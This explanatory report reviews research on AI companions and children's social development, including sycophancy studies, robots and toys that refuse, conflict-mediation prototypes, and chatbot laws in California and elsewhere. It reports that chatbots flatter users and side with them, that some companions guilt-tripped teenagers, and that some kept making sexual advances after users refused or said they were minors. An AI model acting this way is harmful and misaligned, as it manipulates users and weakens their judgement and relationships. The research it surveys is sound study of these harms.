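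The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 Reddit posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes a case in which somebody hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

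The best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because people's approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. If so, the models approved about 87% of the time on the general requests, 48 points above people's 39%.

The zero for the Reddit posts comes from how the researchers chose them, and a second group of people would surely have sided with a few of the writers. The rates for the other two sets count only replies that took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, and the models approved in 47% of such replies, which suggests that a typical model openly approved of about one harmful statement in ten. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

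*Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter to *Science*, questioned the comparison with people. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that popular online comments may not reflect how people respond in real life, where they flatter each other too. For example, a friend who hears about the girl without a seat may well tell her that she deserves better friends.

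In a reply under the same title, Cheng and colleagues said they had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They got similar results with paid online raters. But they accepted that nobody knows whether people close to the user would agree with the user more or less than those judges did. This is the relevant comparison for a child, who would otherwise take her grievance to a parent or a friend.

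### Three experiments on making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. GPT-4o had sided with the writer in all four, but the voters had not. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

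In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. With some participants the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and with others it disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make up |
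|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source made a detectable difference to these two ratings, although participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. Making a chatbot sound less like a friend would therefore probably not reduce the effect.

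The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, and it had the smallest effect. People know a lot about their own quarrels, so a chatbot may be less able to change their minds. Judging from the percentages, willingness to make up averaged about 4.9 after a disapproving chat and 4.4 after an approving one. Both are above the midpoint of the scale, so even people the chatbot backed were, on average, slightly inclined to make amends.

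The researchers did not check whether anyone in the live chat later apologised. The messages come closer to measuring behaviour. Of the participants who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. But they were writing to imaginary people, so apologising had no real consequences for them.

One possible explanation is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Such replies, however kind, would do little to help a child move up Selman's levels of negotiation.

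### Flattery or a telling-off?

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how participants would have felt without any advice. The approving replies may have made people less willing to apologise, or the disapproving ones may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral reply didn't solve this problem, because people often took it as approval.

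People who refuse to apologise are sometimes right. In the imagined dilemmas, voters had at least judged the writer to be in the wrong, but in the live chats nobody had heard the other side, and some participants had presumably been treated badly. A bullied child who asks a chatbot what to do could be worse off with one that always disapproves than with one that always agrees.

In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either an agreeing AI or a neutral one that offered several perspectives and avoided validating the user. After one conversation, people who had talked to the agreeing AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These results don't contradict the *Science*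 experiments, because those measured willingness to apologise. But they suggest that some of the effect in *Science* came from users being told off.

Cheng and Lee also worked on this later research, so it is not an independent check. A different team still needs to repeat the live-chat experiment, ideally adding a third group that gets no advice and a follow-up a few weeks later to see who has made up.

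### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation is very different from talking to a companion every other evening, so Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated use. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations in which agreement could do damage, such as wanting to end a friendship or refusing to help somebody.

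People who used the agreeing AI ended up less satisfied with their real social life (averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale) than people who used the neutral one (5.70), a small gap of 0.2 standard deviations. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as friends and family.

Over three weeks, the agreeing AI did not measurably reduce the time adults spent with others, which is evidence against the simplest kind of displacement, where AI use cuts into time with people. But an AI can replace a particular conversation without taking much time. In a shorter experiment with 592 adults, one chat with the agreeing AI left people feeling that they had already talked about their problem enough, and expecting that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. A teenager who has just quarrelled with her best friend might skip talking to a sister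 who knows them both.

### Why people go back to the flatterer

Participants in the *Science* experiments liked the advice that made them less willing to apologise. They rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the same source again. The paper's title calls this "dependence", which is a strong word for an intention to return. Many participants described the approving AI as objective or fair. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, the effects were stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective.

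In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the psychologist Anat Perry says that agreeable comments make us feel good. People's choices fit that explanation. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 adults try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeing one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to call its advice the most useful.

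A company that judges its product by ratings or return visits therefore has a reason to leave the flattery in. In the earlier calculation, with the lightest penalty, raters who preferred agreement 54.6% of the time would produce a model that agreed 86% of the time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Companies also have some reason to make their AI less agreeable. Nearly half of the 500 adults preferred an AI that didn't simply agree with them, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after people complained that it was too flattering. But the risk of losing customers over obvious flattery gives a company little reason to remove flattery that users mistake for fairness.

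Warning users about the flattery doesn't seem to help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 adults talk to an agreeable chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who didn't see the banner, but they felt about as sure they were right and were no more willing to make up.

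This makes it less reassuring that children know a chatbot isn't a real friend. A 14-year-old can know that it flatters everybody and still come away thinking that her brother owes her an apology.

### Would children react the same way?

Many young people take personal matters to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. Some of these conversations happen outside companion apps. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), which discusses new research by the British regulator Ofcom, notes that a chat about homework can turn to a problem with a friend. *Talking to machines* (2026), from the Australian regulator eSafety, observes that assistants and companions are becoming harder to tell apart.

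Much younger children will also ask a machine about people. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. The researchers gave 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds 21 questions to ask. For each question, the child chose to ask either ChatGPT, which spoke through a tablet, or their mother or father, who was waiting on the phone in a nearby room. Only the one they chose would answer.

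Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Another seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The rest were about understanding other people, for example what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. The average scores work out to these percentages:

| Type of question | Age 6: chose ChatGPT | Age 8: chose ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
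| Facts | 66% | 65% |
| Other people | 70% | 70% |
| The child's own life | 31% | 20% |

The children treated questions about other people much like questions about the moon. This result is striking, but the circumstances favoured ChatGPT, because every child had just chatted with it for about five minutes and it was more novel than a parent. All the children came from one Swedish university city, and the researchers didn't ask them to explain their choices.

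The questions also came from the researchers, not from the children's own quarrels. A fight with a brother involves both how another person thinks and the child's own life, and the children strongly preferred their parents for questions about their own lives. One child explained that "the AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me". That child might well take a quarrel to her mother.

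About half of the children (51%) thought the AI knew the most about things, and only 23% thought their parent did. Yet 82% said the AI could make mistakes. If children are like the adults in the *Science* study, those who see the AI as an impartial expert will be influenced most when it takes their side. Nobody has tested this, and the Uppsala researchers didn't measure whether the AI flattered the children or what the children did with its answers.

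It is also unclear whether a chatbot agrees with children more than their parents do. Some parents always take their child's side. But a chatbot usually has only the child's account, while a parent has often met the other child and may remember that their daughter did the same thing to her friend last week.

No study seems to have measured whether agreeable advice makes children or teenagers less willing to make up. Lee, one of the researchers behind the *Science* experiments, told Education Week that the implications could be even more serious for young people. The article, *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026), also quotes a third-grade teacher in New York who has noticed that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support are less willing to solve problems among themselves. This is what one would expect from the adult experiments, but one teacher's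 impression can't show which came first. Children who dislike dealing with classmates may be more drawn to chatbots.

The effect could be larger in children than in adults, because children have had less practice at imagining the other side of a quarrel, and in Vollmer's experiment they went along with robots' wrong answers when adults did not. But it could also be smaller, because an adult can avoid a friend for months, while an eight-year-old will probably sit near hers the next morning. Friends of that age may be playing together again before either has decided whether to apologise.

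The adult experiments also tested only one kind of compliance, in which the AI gave an opinion on a participant's quarrel with somebody else. It didn't play with participants, take orders from them or let them win. The results are therefore most relevant to a teenager who asks a chatbot for advice, and we can infer little from them about a four-year-old with a talking bear. However, many children may use the same AI in both ways. Many of the 10- to 12-year-olds at a Finnish workshop described AI as a friend, according to the University of Oulu's *Does your child have a friend who is an AI?*

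Stanford University (2026) quotes Cheng as worrying that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. The experiments measured only judgments and intentions, not skills. An adult who already knows how to apologise can decline to do it once without losing the ability. A child who is still learning might lose more by skipping the attempt, but this is an inference from how children learn to negotiate.

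### What teenagers write about their companions

Teenagers' accounts give some idea of what longer relationships with companion chatbots are like. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about such relationships. A language model picked out posts probably written by teenagers aged 13 to 17, but the researchers couldn't check anyone's age. They paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy.

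Several users' accounts fit the worry about companions that need nothing. One described a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner who never asked for anything in return. Another wrote that a chatbot provided most of what they wanted and that their expectations had become harder for real people to meet. This resembles the drop in satisfaction among the adults in Ibrahim's study, though it is one person's own explanation. A third reported using the app almost every day and giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, which is displacement if the account is accurate.

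Some users also said they had played the same characters so often in their chats that they felt their own personalities changing to match. They had written these characters themselves, so the effect they described is different from copying the companion or getting used to ordering it about.

Some companions appeared to make demands. One user's character acted upset whenever the user announced a long absence. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. So a companion can make a teenager feel obliged to it even though it has no needs. But this is poor practice at reciprocity, because nothing the teenager does can benefit the companion, and the second user's guilt discouraged a relationship with a real person.

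Other companions ignored what users wanted. Some users reported that characters kept making sexual advances after the user had refused or said they were underage. These companions set a bad example of how to respond when somebody says no, which is the part of negotiation that an always-compliant companion was supposed to leave out.

Some accounts are more encouraging. One teenager practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush about his feelings. Another used such conversations to work out what they did and didn't want from a relationship. Someone else found it easier to describe panic through an invented scene than to explain it directly. The first account is the most persuasive evidence of social practice, because the teenager then spoke to a real person, who could have said no.

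These posts can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so teenagers who use chatbots casually would rarely appear. Many of the accounts concern Character.AI, and *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) notes that the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025.

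Parents of younger children are often optimistic about voice assistants. In a survey by the Digital Wellness Lab, 61% of parents thought that using them improved their child's ability to connect with others, and 55% thought it improved their child's kindness and civility. Parents see their children every day, so these opinions deserve some weight. But parents can't easily separate a voice assistant's effect from the changes that come with growing up, and a child who speaks kindly to her parents may still refuse to make up with her brother after a quarrel.

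## Would a companion that pushes back do better?

If an AI's agreement makes adults less willing to apologise, one remedy is a companion that sometimes says no. Kahn and colleagues raised this possibility for the eight-year-old with the obliging robot. The robot would refuse some of his commands, as another child would. They had scripted Robovie to object in a similar way. But they concluded that this design also had a serious problem.

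### Kahn's dilemma

A robot that objects lessens the worries about carryover and displacement that an obedient one raises, but it may have to say things that aren't true, as Robovie did when it said it was scared of the dark. Kahn and colleagues, citing the philosopher John Searle, wrote that robots don't have human qualities such as moral standing and arguably never can.

Children may not be able to discount a robot's claims about its feelings. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% of the children wouldn't say yes or no, and one described it as "half living, half not". A child who is that unsure has no good way to judge whether a robot is really frightened.

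Kahn and colleagues admitted that they had "no easy answer". They suggested only that people keep speaking up for what is deepest in human life, such as love, music and free will, and hold robot makers to that standard. This suggestion is hard to turn into instructions for a talking toy.

A more practical idea in Robovie's script is that a companion can push back without claiming that anyone has hurt it. Before it mentioned its feelings, Robovie complained that it hadn't had enough guesses and should be able to finish the round. A player with no feelings could truthfully say the same, and anyone who knows the rules could check. Robovie had also disagreed with an experimenter about where some coral came from, and the experimenter eventually agreed that Robovie was right.

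The children were at least as receptive to Robovie's complaint about the game as to its complaint about the closet, since more of them objected to the interrupted turn. But these were different acts, and every child heard all of Robovie's objections, so we can't tell which one persuaded them.

### Refusing without claiming to be hurt

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples of machines that refuse orders for good reasons that don't depend on having feelings. A robot guide dog doesn't move when its blind owner says "go", because moving isn't safe. A nurse robot leaves one patient's request for water to help another who shows signs of cardiac arrest. A household robot won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic, and another can't make a sandwich because it can't get the ingredients.

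A toy could give a child similar reasons, but some would teach her more about negotiation than others. If it says that her brother hasn't had a turn, she has to deal with him, and he really does want one and might accept a trade. She learns only about the toy's technical limits if it says that it can't follow two people talking at once.

The toy could also hold a child to an agreement. Suppose they take turns choosing the game, and the toy picks cards on its turn. She would rather draw, so she offers to play cards twice tomorrow. If the designer programs the toy to accept some offers and reject others, the child has a reason to think about what she proposes. She has less reason to do so if the toy always insists on cards or always gives in when she asks again. But the toy shouldn't accept any offer in exchange for helping her do something dangerous.

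This is no more dishonest than a chess program that waits for its turn. Children may still believe the toy minds losing, since most of the younger children in Shen's experiment thought Momo had feelings even though it never refused anything. A designer could have the toy say that it has no feelings.

Such honesty doesn't seem to stop children from learning. The University of Chicago's *Does a robot need to pretend to be human?* describes an experiment with 52 pupils in the city's public schools. Some had lessons on emotions and conflict from robots that talked about invented feelings, others from robots that said they had no feelings or friends, and the rest had only their usual classes. Both robot groups learned more of the material than the third group. Pupils often used more of the lesson's vocabulary and problem-solving language with the factual robots. Lauren Wright, who led the research,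 suggested that the invented emotions may have distracted pupils or made them less comfortable.

The robots taught pupils individually, which may explain why they learned more than they would have in a whole-class lesson. The robots were also tutors rather than companions. The results concern pupils' understanding of how to get along with others, which may differ from how they behave in the playground.

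### When the toy won't do it

Nobody seems to have studied how children respond over weeks or months to a companion that refuses and gives its reasons. The closest experiments mostly involve machines that failed to understand. In *Calling for Backup* (Parreira, 2026), a robot misunderstood each of 59 children aged 8 to 10 three times in a row. Like adults in an earlier study, the children reworded their requests, changed their tone and became more emotional. They also disengaged more than the adults, sometimes ignoring the robot for a while or looking for a grown-up. The errors didn't change their opinion of the robot.

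That suggests a few refusals wouldn't put children off a companion. But a child might take it more personally when a robot understands and says no than when it can't understand.

Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, let children decide what a toy should be like and then see whether it behaved that way. Seventy-six children aged 7 to 9 used a program called ToyTalk during a two-week workshop at five summer schools in the south-eastern United States. Each child uploaded a photograph of a familiar toy, described its job, personality and rules, and chatted with an AI version of it on a school computer.

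Of the 71 toy designs that the researchers could classify, 68% included warm qualities such as friendliness, and 41% made the toy a helper or carer. In 58% of the designs, the children wrote rules against rudeness, such as saying bad words or bullying, and in 38% they told the toy not to hurt people. These rules protect people from the toy. The program's questions covered only how the toy should behave, so we don't know whether the children would have written rules to protect the toy from themselves.

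At least one child wanted the toy to disagree. During a workshop using *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, this child told the toy that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, and the toy replied that this happened on Tuesday. The child's settings then included a rule that the toy should correct mistakes in questions, and the child repeated the false statement. Of the 68 children whose messages the researchers analysed, 19 tested their toy with a false statement. Their teachers' lessons on AI mistakes may have encouraged this.

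Xiao and colleagues found 12 episodes in which a toy misunderstood, ignored or refused a child, and in every one the child repeated the request, reworded it or insisted. One toy refused a request to make a child happy, and the child answered, "listen yes you can". The researchers' categories didn't include offering a trade, so we can't tell whether any child tried it. The children may have had no reason to, since an offer is useless if the toy hasn't understood the request.

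The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how the children got along with one another, so its results are better evidence of what children want from a toy than of how it affects them.

### A refusal that the owner can delete

Children using ToyTalk could rewrite their toy's rules at any time. When a toy did something unexpected, they usually corrected it or argued with it. They changed its settings and tried again in only three of 58 such episodes. That is encouraging if the goal is for children to deal with a refusal by talking, but these children had used the program for less than two weeks, and most weren't trying to get around a deliberate refusal.

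In Mia's coin game, a toy could play the Grim strategy, never sharing again once she has refused, without wanting the coins. With an 80% chance of another round each time, Mia could expect 15 coins from always sharing and 9 from always keeping, just as with a human partner. But if she could reset the toy so that it forgot her refusal, she would lose this incentive to share.

Now suppose she can clear the toy's memory after each round. She keeps while it shares, gets 5 coins, wipes its memory and repeats this. Her expected total is 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 coins, the same as she would get by exploiting a partner who always shares.

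Resetting might take some effort. If each reset is as bad for her as losing *c* coins, and she resets four times on average, her expected total is 25 − 4*c*, so sharing is better only if *c* is more than 2.5. If a reset takes one tap, the toy's refusals give her almost no reason to treat it fairly.

Making a companion less obedient may achieve little unless its designer also limits the child's ability to reset it. A teenager can usually start a new chat when a conversation with a chatbot becomes awkward, but a friend will still remember what she said. Parents could control the reset, though the child might then spend her time negotiating with them.

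### Practising on a stubborn friend

Children could practise with a difficult character for twenty minutes in a simulation built for that purpose, so a companion doesn't have to push back all the time. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) tested such a simulation with 28 Israeli children aged 9 to 11.

Each child joined a group chat on a screen that looked like WhatsApp. In the chat, a boy called Sagi was refusing to invite his good friend Reut to his birthday party because it was for boys only. Software played Sagi and Reut. A third character, a mentor called Lilo, advised the child with a traffic light: red to stop, yellow to think about the other side, and green for a constructive message.

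Sagi started at the most stubborn of four levels and became easier to persuade if the child argued well. After two or three good messages in a row, such as a compromise or an attempt to consider both sides, the system moved him down one level. Aggressive or unhelpful messages kept him at the same level. A child therefore needed at least six good messages to reach the easiest level, and children sent an average of ten in a session. About 18% of the turns took place at that level.

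This is much closer to bargaining than giving orders to a toy is, because the other character's response depends on what the child says. However, the system kept serious insults from the characters. If a child wrote "You're so annoying, everyone thinks so", the mentor stepped in and neither Sagi nor Reut saw the message. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the child doesn't find out how a friend reacts to an insult.

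Afterwards the children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence rose from 4.85 to 5.77 when the messages were aimed at them, and from 4.58 to 5.38 when aimed at another child. But the strategies they said they would use barely changed. The study had no comparison group, and an experimenter read the confidence questions aloud, so some children may have tried to give an encouraging answer. The researchers held one session with each child and didn't check what happened later in the children's own group chats.

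Confidence may also be a poor guide to skill. Elbaum and colleagues describe a randomised trial of IMBUE, a similar training system for adults, in which participants' skills carried over to new situations but their gains in confidence did not. People who trained with Rehearsal, another system for adults, used more cooperative strategies in an actual conflict than a control group given teaching materials. These trials make Lilo's approach more promising, though the participants already had decades of experience with real conflicts.

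In the IMBUE trial, people who got feedback during the simulation did better than those who practised without it. If that is also true of children, a companion that pushes back may not teach them much without a mentor to give feedback. One boy in the Lilo study complained that he could usually persuade his real friends, but not these characters. Practising with a companion that won't give in could teach a child that there is no point in arguing.

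The children in Lilo also had no personal stake in the dispute they were helping to settle, which was about somebody else's party. This gave them practice at mediation more than at negotiation. To practise negotiation, a child might have to persuade Sagi to move the party because it clashed with the child's own.

Using physical robots instead of on-screen characters to teach children mediation hasn't yet shown a clear benefit. Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, had 12 pupils aged 9 to 11 mediate a scripted quarrel, six with two small robots and six with characters on a tablet. The pupils read their lines aloud and chose phrases to fill some of the gaps. Many said they felt better about themselves afterwards, but their quiz scores didn't show that they had learned about mediation, and the two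 groups didn't differ significantly. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than one and a half standard deviations.

### A robot that steps into a real quarrel

A machine can also help children negotiate without taking part as a rival. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018) studied 32 pairs of children aged 3 to 6 who played for 50 minutes with a small yellow robot called Keepon. The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of two conditions. In one, Keepon only led the play session and told the children when to change activities. In the other, it also helped when they fought over a toy.

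*How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less* (Travers, 2018) describes a study in which researchers gave children toys chosen to cause conflict, including an ice-cream set with only one cone and a remote-control car with only one controller. When a conflict began, the robot, Keepon, announced it and asked the children how everyone could get what they wanted. If they had no ideas, it suggested some. When Keepon helped, the children were about four times more likely to resolve a conflict constructively, for example by trading or playing rock-paper-scissors.

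This experiment provides stronger evidence than the Lilo study because it had a comparison condition and the children negotiated with each other. Both children wanted the cone, and either could refuse a bad offer. Keepon's role resembled that of the mothers who learned to mediate between siblings.

The experiment measured what children did with the robot's help, though, so it doesn't show that they could manage without it. Some children came back to Keepon when they had another disagreement and then settled it faster. They may have been learning how to resolve conflicts or just to go to the robot for help. Most of the children came from middle- or high-income families, and the results might differ for children who have been taught less about conflict.

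Keepon also had a hidden operator controlling it. Shen, Slovak and Jung found that pointing out the start of a conflict was a key part of the robot's job. That could be hard for a toy to do by itself; Gabbo, for example, sometimes couldn't tell a parent's voice from a child's. To be useful, a toy would need to notice a fight over the car without interrupting a friendly argument about pirates.

Other researchers have tried robots in groups where one child may be left out. Gillet, van den Bos and Leite built a robot that monitored how well children were working together and adapted its behavior in response (*A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*). They tested it with 39 children in Sweden, a third of whom had arrived in the country within the previous two years.

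Children may even listen to a robot more than to an adult. In an online discussion hosted by STEM for All (2019), the researcher Michael Tscholl said that children in one project readily took turns when a robot asked them to, but were much less willing when a human mediator asked. This was an informal remark, and the robot's novelty may explain the difference.

### What parents and experts want

Adults asked about teenagers' AI companions often want the companions to push back to some extent, but they disagree about when this should happen and who should hear about it. For the main study in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology, who read extracts from real conversations between young people aged 13 to 21 and characters on Character.AI.

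Parents tended to react to single events, and could call a conversation high-risk after one mention of suicide or one flirtatious remark. Experts paid more attention to patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the AI. Many parents therefore wanted to hear about a wide range of sensitive topics, including bullying and drugs, while experts generally preferred to alert parents only in a crisis. One expert thought teenagers wouldn't feel safe using a companion if they knew their parents were watching.

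Parents also worried that a companion would promote values that conflicted with their own, while experts worried more about social skills. Some participants thought an agreeable AI removes the disagreements and awkward moments that help young people learn to handle relationships. The parents' concern is a problem for companions that refuse on moral grounds, because a company would have to decide whose morals to use. Most parents would want a chatbot to refuse to help a boy bully a classmate, but they might disagree about whether it should help him write to a girlfriend.

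Participants generally disliked flat refusals, which they thought could frustrate teenagers or make them look for the same thing elsewhere. They preferred "soft stops", in which a character steers away from a topic while staying in the story. They also wanted companions to ask questions that encourage reflection and to show care without suggesting that the relationship is mutual.

A soft stop, such as a character suddenly remembering that he has to be somewhere else, may be kinder than a refusal, but it is worse practice at negotiation because the teenager gets an excuse and can't respond to the real reason. "I can't do that, but we could write a different ending" would be honest and would give her something to discuss. The study didn't test either approach with teenagers.

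### When a refusal becomes pressure

Push-back could easily become a way to keep children using a product. Robovie's final objection was to going into the closet, and the equivalent for a toy at home would be pleading not to be switched off. Some toys already keep talking after a child tells them to stop, and a company could describe this as teaching children to respect others. A designer can avoid the problem by letting a companion refuse any request except a request to stop. It could decline a third round of the same game, but it would go quiet immediately when the child said goodnight.

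Even an honest companion could have too much influence. Children tested by Vollmer and colleagues went along with robots' wrong answers. Similarly, a child who was right about a quarrel might accept a toy's view because it disagreed with her confidently. If children copy companions, as some of the sharing experiments suggest, a toy that never compromises could also make them more stubborn. After each session, Elbaum and colleagues told the children that they didn't endorse Sagi's behaviour.

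Children also can't easily practise reciprocity with a partner that has nothing to gain or lose. A toy programmed to insist on its turn can make a child wait, and one programmed to remember a broken promise can make her regret it. But nobody benefits when she lets the toy choose the game. A design that gets her to let her brother choose has an advantage, because he will enjoy it.

Some children may need patience more than opposition. Several Lilo users liked that nobody would hold their mistakes against them, and one pointed out that a bad message on WhatsApp can still count against you a week later. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study thought companions could give shy teenagers somewhere to practise. A boy whose classmates turn him away every lunchtime probably doesn't need a companion that also refuses to play with him.

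Designers could handle this by keeping practice separate from everyday help. Elbaum and colleagues restricted Lilo to an invented quarrel. Some children wanted to consult it about real ones, and two asked for more concrete help, such as replies they could send. The researchers cite a study of high school mathematics in which students who practised with an assistant that gave them finished solutions later scored lower than students who had never used one. An assistant that gave hints didn't have this effect. If learning to negotiate works the same way, a companion that writes a child's apology for her could do more harm than one that asks what she wants to say.

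Most of these ideas still need testing. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that researchers had proposed many safeguards for young people using AI but built few and evaluated fewer. The evaluations often measured how well the software worked, which is easier to measure than whether children were safer. Results for the designs discussed here don't show whether children later negotiated better with their own friends.

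| Design | Which of the four features it changes | Strength of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that claims feelings or fair treatment | Obedience, agreement and, by pretending, no claims of its own | Weak: most of the 90 children thought it was wrong to stop its turn, but there was no obedient robot for comparison | Kahn and colleagues |
| Machine that refuses because of rules, other people or its limits | Obedience and sometimes agreement | Untested as a way to teach children negotiation | *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* |
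| Robot that says it has no feelings | None, though it makes the lack of needs explicit | Moderate for lesson knowledge: 52 pupils with comparison groups | University of Chicago |
| Stubborn simulated friend with a mentor | Obedience, agreement and, by pretending, no claims of its own | Weak: 28 children, one session and no comparison group | Elbaum and colleagues |
| Robots that act out a quarrel | Agreement, within a script | Very weak: 12 pupils and no clear learning | Shrestha and colleagues |
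| Robot mediator | Obedience, because it interrupts the children | Moderate for immediate help: 64 children and random assignment; untested for lasting skills | Shen, Slovak and Jung |
| Toy whose character the child designs | Ownership, by giving the child more control | Weak: 76 children and no comparison group | Xiao and colleagues |
| Chatbot with soft stops and emotional distance | Obedience and agreement | Opinion only: 21 parents and experts | Yu and colleagues |

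## Which rules and family practices does the evidence support?

Lawmakers have started to regulate agreeable AI companions, while researchers are still building prototypes of companions that push back. California alone has passed at least three laws on companion chatbots since 2025. Lawmakers wrote much of this legislation in response to the suicides of teenagers who had long conversations with chatbots, so most of its clauses deal with self-harm, sexual content or privacy. Only a few affect how much a companion flatters children or encourages them to depend on it.

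### What the laws require

The first of California's laws, SB 243, passed in 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for legislators. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep out sexually explicit material.

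Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that a more ambitious bill that year would originally have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, but amendments narrowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it, and Newsday quotes his concern that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

Eleven months later, on 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a law on chatbots for minors and another that bans a whole class of toys. The chatbot law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

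The toy law forbids anyone to make or sell a toy for children under 16 that includes a companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives an end date of 1 January 2031 but no start date, so the ban should begin on 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed this year take effect. In early December, Belsky's *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026) still described the ban as a future event. Families can keep the toys they have, because the law covers possession only when the owner intends to sell.

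Adam's Law also deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect users known to be minors, including the reminders every three hours. The replacement rules have a delayed start, but the deletion does not. Based on the law's text, California's children therefore seem likely to have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

No comparable federal law exists yet, but the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* (IAPP) reports that Josh Hawley, the bill's sponsor, called the approach "very modest" because companies could still offer children chatbots for learning and leisure. In June, *States Move Ahead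 with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) described federal action as uncertain.

Rules elsewhere differ widely. The EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits people's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its new toy safety regulation requires manufacturers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. Australian industry codes require companies to keep companion chatbots from exposing children to sexual material or encouraging self-harm. China's internet regulator came closest to addressing displacement. Its December 2025 draft rules prohibited companies from designing human-like AI services to replace social interaction, and required a guardian's consent before a minor could use one for emotional companionship.

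| Rule | Status | Clauses on flattery, dependence or time with friends |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force, but its rules for known minors are due to lapse | Break reminders only |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed; main duties from July 2027 | Flattery, emotional reliance and time limits |
| California SB 867 | Signed; should apply from January 2027 to January 2031 | None, but it removes the toys from sale |
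| Federal GUARD Act | Bill approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 | None needed, since it would ban companions for minors |
| Oregon's companion bill | Passed by the legislature | Pretending to depend emotionally on a minor |
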